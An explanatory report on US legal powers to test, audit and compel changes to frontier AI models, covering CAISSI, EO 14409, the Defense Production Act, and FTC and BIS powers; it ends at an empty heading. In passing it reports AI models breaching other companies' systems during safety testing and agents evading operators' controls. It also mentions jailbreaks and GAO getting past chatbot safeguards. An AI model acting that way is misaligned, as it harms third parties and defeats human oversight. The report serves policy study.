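# Legal authority for government audits and remedial action against dangerous AI models in the United States

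## What a government audit of an AI model is, and what federal law now provides

In a government audit of an AI model, officials or people working for them examine whether a developer's tests and safeguards are sound and whether its safety claims are true. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which laws and bills identify by the computing power used in training, by cost, or by what the models can do in tests. The concern is that these models may have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help cause mass harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or by letting the model escape human control.

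In general, as of December 2026, the US federal government can test a frontier model if the developer agrees, and it can compel some information. Congress has not passed a law specifically to make developers fix dangerous models, so officials who want a model fixed or halted have to look for that power in laws passed for other reasons. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when its order under export control law took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days.

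A legal memorandum from before 2025, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, surveys those other laws in eleven sections, in order of likely usefulness. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct and question industry for national defense, comes first. Export controls come second, a ranking that looks sound after June 2026. The Atomic Energy Act and copyright law come much lower. The memorandum concludes that existing law could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and release of models. That conclusion does not settle whether officials may issue an order against one model, which is a much smaller step.

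Ball and Frazier (2026) came to a similar view on compulsory testing in *Kicking the Tires*, a month before that order. They found no clear power for the president to force a developer to submit a model for vetting, and thought compelled disclosure of a model did not fit neatly anywhere in the DPA. They also argued that the government hardly needs the power, since the leading developers already let it test their models. That may be right about testing, but voluntary access does not help when a developer agrees to the test and then disputes the result.

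### Testing, inspecting, auditing and ordering

People use "audit" for at least four different acts, which call for different skills and, more to the point here, different legal powers.

Testing a model means giving it tasks and examining its responses. Specialists call such a test an evaluation, and it can measure either what the model is able to do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a model, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. A model may be able to plan a cyberattack and still refuse every ordinary user who asks, so testers who want to measure its ability prefer a version with the safeguards off. Both kinds of test require the model or a connection to it, but not the company's files.

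In a records inspection, the inspector reads test results, incident reports and the documents behind a release decision, and can learn what the developer knew, and when, without examining the model itself. But records can be complete and accurate and still describe bad tests.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or AI systems deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. An audit of red-teaming assesses how well this testing was done. Suppose a developer reports 5,000 failed attempts to get its model's help with a dangerous virus. An inspector can confirm that the log contains 5,000 failures, but an auditor would also examine who made the attempts and how. The auditor might find that none of the attackers had any training in virology, that they gave up after one refusal, or that they tested an earlier version of the model than the one now on sale. The auditor therefore needs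 access to the records and the people who did the testing, and usually to the model as well, to repeat some of the attacks.

Unlike an audit, a remedial order is a legally binding command to restrict, correct, withdraw or stop using a model. Officials need good evidence to issue such an order wisely, but test results don't give them the legal power to issue it. If government testers who have only an agreement to test find that an unreleased model gives usable help with a weapon, they can tell the developer, and perhaps other agencies, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

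The word "audit" now also refers to safety assessments under an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026. Internal and external auditors are to carry out the assessments, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, companies that had signed agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. These audits may be good, but they are not government audits, because the company hires the auditor and only its own promise binds it to the deadline.

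### What makes a demand binding

Under American administrative law, a federal agency can compel only what a statute lets it compel. If a developer refuses an agency's demand for test results, the agency has to show a court that a statute authorizes the demand. Otherwise the court will not enforce it, even if the demand is sensible. The president similarly needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power.

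The kind of document an official relies on matters. A statute is a law that Congress passes, and it can bind a company directly and attach penalties. Examples include the DPA and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorizes export controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

Agencies write regulations to fill in the details of a statute, ordinarily after publishing a draft and taking comments. A regulation binds companies much as a statute does, provided the agency has stayed within what Congress authorised. Even a short grant of power can lead to very detailed regulations. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts more than 3,000 entries on the control list in the Export Administration Regulations, which covers items that exporters need a licence to send abroad or to certain countries.

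An executive order is a written direction from the president to executive branch officials that cites the authority on which the president is acting, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains. It reaches a private company only where it directs an agency to use a power the agency already has. A later president can cancel it with a signature, as happened to the 2023 duty to report safety tests. The 2026 order on frontier models, EO 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), closes with the usual terms that officials must carry it out consistently with applicable law and that it gives nobody a right that a court could enforce against the government.

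Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is not legally binding on its own. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued ten practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. The recommended steps include notifying the government, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. A developer breaks no law merely by ignoring the practices. If a statute or contract requires someone to follow NIST guidance, the obligation comes from that statute or contract.

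### The agencies

- NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary standards and does not regulate AI developers.
- CAISSI is NIST's center for testing frontier models. Its remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with the focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks.
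- BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls and surveys defense-related industries.
- The NSA, or National Security Agency, is the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under EO 14409.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks. Its binding directives go to federal agencies and not to AI developers.
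- The FTC, or Federal Trade Commission, enforces consumer protection law, including the law against deceiving customers.
- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, whose scientists and supercomputers the president assigned to AI research in the programme that White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) introduced as the Genesis Mission.
- The Defense Department, which recent orders call the Department of War, buys and uses AI models as well as housing the NSA.

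The people best placed to judge whether a model is dangerous work mostly at CAISSI, the NSA and the national laboratories, but BIS and the FTC hold most of the powers to compel a developer to act. CAISSI's findings do not oblige a developer to do anything. When the center, then called CAISI, announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it referred to "voluntary product improvements". An official with an alarming test result therefore usually needs a second agency to compel the developer to act.

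In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as one reason, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information.

### From the 2023 reporting duty to the June 2026 order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the DPA to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Mythos, from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Ball and Frazier report that the UK AI Security Institute then found Mythos could, with some reliability, complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about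 20 hours. On 2 June President Trump signed EO 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a fundamental change from a hands-off policy. The Commerce Department's order against the two Anthropic models, issued the same month, was mandatory.

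### CAISSI's three names, and "super intelligence"

The testing center has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the word "safety" was dropped from its mission as well as its name, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order of 29 September 2026, and the press was using that name by 12 October. Older documents, such as agreements with the AI Safety Institute and evaluations by CAISI, use the earlier names for the same center.

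The September order, EO 14434, also requires "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" in federal correspondence, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Regulations and contracts already issued keep their wording. SI means whatever federal statute already calls artificial intelligence. That definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, so it includes a program that recommends films.

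As TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out, researchers use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, and proposals in Congress to ban "superintelligence" refer to that sort of system. The new name also doesn't change the rules for federal users, according to guidance described in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The September order did, however, ask officials to propose a new statutory definition. If Congress adopted one, the change would have legal effect, because a definition determines which systems a law covers.

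### No frontier-model statute by December 2026

Congress could grant the missing power with a single act but has not done so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2 December 2026) described the states as regulating AI in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Two days later, AP found several bills and drafts circulating in Congress, some of them bipartisan, but no clear consensus on which ideas might become law. One of the more developed proposals, the FRONTIER Act, was still being rewritten at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the bill's Democratic author, Representative Lori Trahan, was considering going ahead without her Republican co-author.

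The annual defense bill is the AI-related measure most likely to pass soon. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three AI measures to it, but according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, all three would limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. None would give officials new power over dangerous American models. As of 4 December, the bill had not passed.

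That leaves the Congress that convenes in January 2027, which will have Democratic majorities in both houses alongside a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects a push there for frontier-model safety legislation but regards its scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. In November, the Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, published a list of what it wants from that Congress. Lau and colleagues report that the list includes a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

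## Testing a model with the developer's agreement

Federal testers examine frontier models before release with the developers' consent. CAISI does this under agreements with five companies. EO 14409 added a separate process, much of it secret, in which the NSA director decides which models need the closest examination.

### CAISSI and its agreements

Congress has never passed a law creating CAISSI. The center is part of NIST, which works on AI under the U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence*. That section authorizes NIST to work on research, standards and voluntary guidance, but not to inspect companies or give them orders. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026 that the center still lacked permanent legal standing. The House Science Committee (2026) has drafted text that would give the center that standing.

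Until something like that passes, the commerce secretary can rename or redirect the center without going back to Congress. The center's leadership has also been unsteady. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November the head of NIST was also acting director of the center, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which put the center's budget at $10 million a year. Britain spends about eight times as much on its counterpart.

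OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum gave the center access to its major new models before and after public release. The center and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the center planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI policy.

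The center, then called CAISI, said that developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the testing, and they give regular feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so that evaluators can use secret knowledge of subjects such as weapons design. By May the center had finished more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

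Neither announcement included a deadline for handing over a model, a duty to publish results or a right to delay a release. The findings go to the developer and the officials involved.

### What the tests have found

In December 2024 the center and its British counterpart published an early evaluation done under this arrangement, a pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. The American testers gave o1 a set of 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to break into a system or crack a code. It solved 45% of them, and the best of the older models used for comparison solved 35%, a difference of four puzzles. This suggests that o1 was somewhat better at hacking than its predecessors, but the test has no threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release, and the agreements don't specify who should set one.

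The center has also tested models without their developers' agreement. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The center didn't need DeepSeek's permission because the company had published the models' weights. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

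NIST (2025) reported that the center's tests under the agreements had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had described improvements they made as a result. This is probably the best evidence for the voluntary approach, since the companies fixed the problems without being ordered to. But a company has its own reasons to fix a security hole that its customers would complain about. Voluntary compliance would be harder to get if a finding called for delaying a profitable model.

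Outsiders now have little chance of learning whether that has happened, because the center has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, the Associated Press reported. In the same article, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, said that earlier methods checked only whether an agent had finished its task, such as booking the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way. Finding such mistakes requires examining every step, and there is still no standard way to do so.

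### EO 14409 step by step

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a testing process. They were to consult NIST and the president's cyber and science advisers, among others.

They first had to create a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests with a secret pass mark, for "advanced cyber capabilities". This part of the order mentions no other capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent help with a dangerous pathogen would apparently fall below the threshold. Government testing for biological and chemical risks therefore still rests mainly on CAISI's agreements.

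The director of the NSA then decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered but not how close it was to the threshold.

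If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The window in the order's text is earlier than the 30-day review before public release that press accounts often describe. If a developer planned to give a model to a few banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April, the government's access could start on 30 January. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order. While officials have the model, they are supposed to protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks and theft.

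The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is largely for defense. An electricity company, for example, can use the model to find and fix security holes in its own software before criminals have a model as capable. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that officials should help get access to such tools.

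The last clause of section 3 bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and a later section preserves agencies' statutory powers. The clause therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export control law against Anthropic that same month.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to release it. Although the tests and the pass mark are classified, the framework itself is not, and officials chose to keep it private, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Officials showed the final text to company representatives at a meeting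 in early August but did not give them a copy or let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

Most public information about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that the framework covers closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either of those criteria. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

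The exception for open models is a large one. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it after release, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Early warning therefore matters most for open models. The government can test an open model as soon as it is released, as it did with DeepSeek's models, but by then anyone else can run it.

At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This is sensible because testing an early version may reveal little about the released product. But a developer a few weeks from launch has less time to change the model and could lose more money by changing it.

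In September, companies still did not know how to start the process or who would review their models, and one person told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The September accord between Trump and six companies did not answer these questions, because it concerns the companies' own controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the signers agreed to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters.

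### When a developer refuses, or releases the model anyway

A developer can decline to take part without penalty under the order. Officials could still test the model after release, as any customer can. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did this covertly in the spring of 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards on all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, in under 12 hours of testing each. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the platforms, but the exercise shows that investigators can learn something useful about safeguards without a developer's help. However, such testing can start only after the model is public, and it doesn't give investigators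 a version with the safeguards removed.

A developer can also use a model only internally, in which case the 30-day window never begins, because it is counted back from a planned release to partners. Such models can still do harm. By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The version of the framework that companies saw had no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

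The order does not forbid a developer from submitting a model, getting a bad result and releasing it anyway. A covered designation opens the way to early access for the government and its partners, but has no other legal effect on the release. A company's own warnings have no legal effect on the release either. OpenAI released its Astra model although it was the first to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk.

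Officials would still have some options, most of which help potential victims without changing the model. They could warn other agencies, or use the clearinghouse that the order creates for finding and patching software flaws. Ball and Frazier also suggest that CAISSI could pass a worrying result to CISA. If CISA's director concluded that a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently, the agency could draw on a federal fund to help hospitals, local governments and companies defend themselves. They think the mass release of a model with strong hacking skills would probably meet this test. That seems optimistic, because it is hard to show that an incident is specific and imminent when nobody knows who will attack whom. Money for defenses against hacking also would not help much if the model's dangerous skill were in biology.

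### The argument over voluntary testing

Ball and Frazier's case for leaving testing voluntary is partly legal. Besides the DPA, they considered whether a president could force developers into a review under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency, or under the Communications Act of 1934. They concluded that either statute would need a strained reading that courts would probably reject.

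The rest of their case concerns incentives. No developer wants headlines saying that it skipped federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, and a company that cooperates may help avert a compulsory system. They therefore expected that developers might accept testing two or three weeks before a general release. Developers have been willing to participate so far. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, the day their article appeared.

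But they defended a system in which CAISI would reach its conclusions through objective, publicly disclosed evaluations. Since then, the president has ordered a classified benchmark and CAISI has stopped publishing. The incentives they describe also depend on the public learning the results, because a company has less to fear from a headline about a failed test if nobody outside the government can find out about it.

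Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight. He said in November that outside testing firms can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his bill, which would make NSA review compulsory. Gottheimer's argument is strongest for a developer with little reputation to protect, and we can't infer much about how such a developer would behave from the five large companies on the present list.

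Other critics think the system is already less voluntary than officials claim. The Next Web called it a "de facto gating mechanism", because companies never see the test's contents or pass mark and so cannot challenge it. Before the framework was finished, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether it was truly voluntary as an open question. The Commerce Department had also just taken two models offline in June, which must make a request from the same government harder for developers to refuse.

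One such request became public in September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. EO 14409 does not mention withholding models from allies, yet Anthropic appears to have gone along, and did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The institute also depends on voluntary access, and it lost that access here because another government asked. This is fairly good evidence that the largest developers treat a White House request almost as an instruction. It doesn't show that they would delay a release after a bad test result, which would cost them much more.

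Smaller companies have a different complaint. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a firm officials have not briefed must decide whether to join a process it cannot read about. Critics quoted by Nolan worry that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Competitors of the chosen trusted partners have a similar worry, since early access to a powerful model has commercial as well as defensive value.

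Another dispute is over who checks the testers. The NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch a mistake. CAISSI might have provided a second opinion, but officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics told the Associated Press that CAISSI's findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

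The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be inexpensive and reveal nothing about the classified tests. Using the research centers is a less complete solution because, although they don't depend on developers for money, many depend on the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and also houses the NSA.

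## Compelling a developer to hand over records and test results

If a developer refuses to cooperate, officials can demand information under several laws. These laws cover matters such as arms supply, smuggling and false advertising, and some apply to AI better than others.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and tells officials that its red-teamers could not get any help from it with a biological weapon. The officials doubt this and ask for complete, unedited transcripts of the red-teaming, logs of how the company's staff and AI agents have used the model internally, and access to the model with its safeguards off so that government scientists can run their own tests. The developer refuses all three requests.

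### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the DPA, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, gives the president the broadest power. The president can obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". (A subpoena is a legal command to produce documents or testify.) The president can also require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect "the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of anyone. An earlier president delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

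The legal threshold for using this power is low. The President does not need an emergency, and the information need only be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforcing or administering the Defense Production Act (DPA). Since 2003 the text has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, a term the DPA defines to include homeland security.

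Someone with authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and officials must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A developer that had let CAISSI test its model might argue that the government already had adequate data. That argument would be weak against a demand for the company's own transcripts, which CAISSI's tests don't contain, but stronger against a demand for a second round of government testing.

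If a developer ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so contempt or prison for an executive is the more serious threat. But going to court takes time, and section 705 does not stop the developer from releasing the model in the meantime.

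### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's October 2023 order, EO 14110, applied this power to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS listed what their developers had to report: their training activities, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests along with any steps taken in response. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

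BIS first collected answers through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a standing rule requiring developers to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. The rule would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Companies would also have had to answer BIS's follow-up questions, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* noted. BIS wanted any red-team results on whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, found and exploited software flaws, or could copy itself.

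The red-teaming part of the duty concerned results, and a developer could probably have met it with a summary. The officials in the example want raw transcripts, so they would be asking for more than the government did in 2024.

President Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as EO 14148. Trump called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome, CIO Dive reported. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the information, and with it the developers' duty to report. Section 705 remained in force because only Congress can repeal a statute, and so did the older delegation to the Commerce Department. BIS could therefore send AI developers a new survey if the administration wanted one. It still surveys other industries, and in November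 2026 it and the Defense Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defense, according to Newsroom America.

### Whether section 705 is still in force

Section 705 was in force on 5 December 2026 but was due to expire six days later. Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress revived it until January 2026 and then extended it to 30 September. A stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

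Another extension seems likely. Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, said on 5 December that negotiators would probably extend the stopgap into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. The new law would need a separate provision for the DPA, as the September law did. A House committee has also voted 41–0 for a bill to renew the Act until September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

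If Congress does not renew the DPA in time, it is unclear whether the president would keep the section 705 power. Section 705 grants that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the DPA has a separate expiry clause, and section 705 is not among the four exempt provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The government could argue that the two-year phrase must have some effect, and a developer could reply that an expired section cannot extend itself. The developer's argument seems slightly better, because Congress exempted other provisions but not this one. Whichever argument is stronger, a developer that wanted delay could litigate the question. It could still be punished for an earlier refusal, because the DPA preserves cases over offences committed before the expiry date.

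The government might also be able to use *Data collection authority of President*, a section of the U.S. Code's laws governing the military. It grants a power nearly identical to the one in the Defense Production Act (DPA), but for carrying out several chapters of military law instead of the DPA. Officials would therefore have to tie their demand to one of those chapters.

### The argument over how far section 705 reaches

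Critics of the 2023 reporting duty argued that the Defense Production Act is for producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds both objections legally dubious. This seems right, since a demand for information restricts nothing and section 705 of the Act does not require an emergency.

The memorandum expresses more doubt about the open-ended reporting duty. EO 14110 required reports on an "ongoing basis", whereas BIS has mostly used section 705 for surveys that record an industry's condition at one moment. Before 2024, it had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. The memorandum also notes that President George H. W. Bush, on renewing the Act in 1992, objected to peacetime collection of industrial data as an intrusion on American businesses. His remark doesn't bind a court, but it would help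 a company argue that the government was stretching an old power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended its proposal by tying each kind of information to the defense industry. It argued that the military's suppliers were going to build these models into weapons and security software, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could disable them. BIS added that the government had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. The argument is reasonable, but BIS also said publicly that the information would be vital for ensuring that the technology met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". A company's lawyers would quote that line to argue that the real aim was safety regulation.

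Ball and Frazier doubt that the DPA reaches the model itself. They describe the part of the Act that contains section 705 as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest. They think the usual purpose of section 705's information power is to find weak points in supply chains, and that a model with little direct connection to a specific defense effort would be a poor fit.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because the memorandum mostly covers reports, while Ball and Frazier discuss the model itself. Red-team transcripts are records, and a demand for them would probably survive a legal challenge if BIS described it as part of a study of the defense industry. Internal-use logs are records too, but BIS would need to explain why it wanted all of them. It would struggle to justify demanding a log of every employee's use for a year, but could much more easily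 justify demanding a log of the occasions when the model attacked another system.

Of the items the government might demand, access for testing is the one it may lack authority to compel. Its best argument is that model weights are "property," which the president may inspect. But inspecting a machine normally means looking at it, and officials want to run the model for weeks with its safeguards removed. No court has decided whether "inspection" covers this, and a cautious official would not count on it.

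### FTC orders and investigative demands

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act gives the FTC permanent power to order companies to file special reports or answer specific questions in writing about their business and practices. The FTC does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Banks and some transport and telephone businesses are exempt, but AI developers are not.

The FTC has already used this power on the AI industry. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships within 45 days. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children. The 2025 orders are a fairly close precedent for asking how a developer tested its model for dangerous capabilities. The FTC usually limits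 such studies to nine companies because federal paperwork law requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more. This limit is not much of a constraint here because there are so few frontier developers.

A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the order. If the company doesn't answer, the FTC can seek a court order and can also send a notice of default, which starts a daily penalty after 30 days. Courts have given the agency broad leeway here. In a 1950 case about reports the FTC had demanded from salt producers, the Supreme Court held that an agency's demand is proper if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite, and seeks reasonably relevant information.

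In the example, the FTC could use section 6(b) to require a detailed written account of the red-teaming and of internal use. The statute refers only to reports and written answers, but the FTC's orders often ask for documents as well, so it could try to obtain the transcripts. It could not use section 6(b) to run its own tests. The process is also slow. FTC staff published their report on the January 2024 orders a year later, and a frontier model may already have a successor by then.

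When the FTC suspects a violation of consumer protection law, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The FTC can demand documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony, but it must identify the conduct under investigation and the law that the conduct may have broken. In 2023 the FTC sent one of these demands to OpenAI, asking among other things about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people.

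A civil investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would be a good way to get a developer's test transcripts if the developer had made safety claims to customers. If the company advertised that its model gives no help with biological weapons and the transcripts show otherwise, they are direct evidence of deception. Internal logs would be relevant only if they related to what the company had told the public. If the developer had made no public claim, the FTC could still investigate an unfair practice, but it would have to connect the model's danger to substantial harm to consumers. A company that resists must ask the FTC to cancel the demand, usually within 20 days, and only a court can force it to comply.

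### BIS's powers to investigate exports

BIS has separate investigative powers under ECRA, which, unlike the DPA, has no expiry date. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement*, the commerce secretary can "require, inspect, and obtain books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the export control law, and can compel testimony by subpoena. A district court can enforce the subpoena, as it can under section 705.

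Officials may use these powers only to enforce export controls, but those controls cover more than shipments abroad. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If BIS required a licence for a model and some of the developer's engineers were foreign citizens, an export investigator would need to know who had used the model and when. The internal-use logs would show this, so these powers are the strongest ones for obtaining the logs.

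The transcripts are less directly connected to export controls. BIS could argue that it needs them to decide whether the model's abilities make a licence necessary, or whether the company described the model truthfully in an application. The argument is weaker if the company has not applied for a licence and nobody suspects a violation.

ECRA is also better worded than the DPA for gaining access to the model itself. BIS can inspect "items, in any form" that are subject to export controls, and the regulations treat software as an item. It can also inspect before granting a licence. Neither provision mentions weeks of testing, but a developer waiting for a licence would have a strong reason to agree to it. Export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published for anyone to use, so these powers would usually not extend to an open model.

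### CISA's subpoena and incident reports

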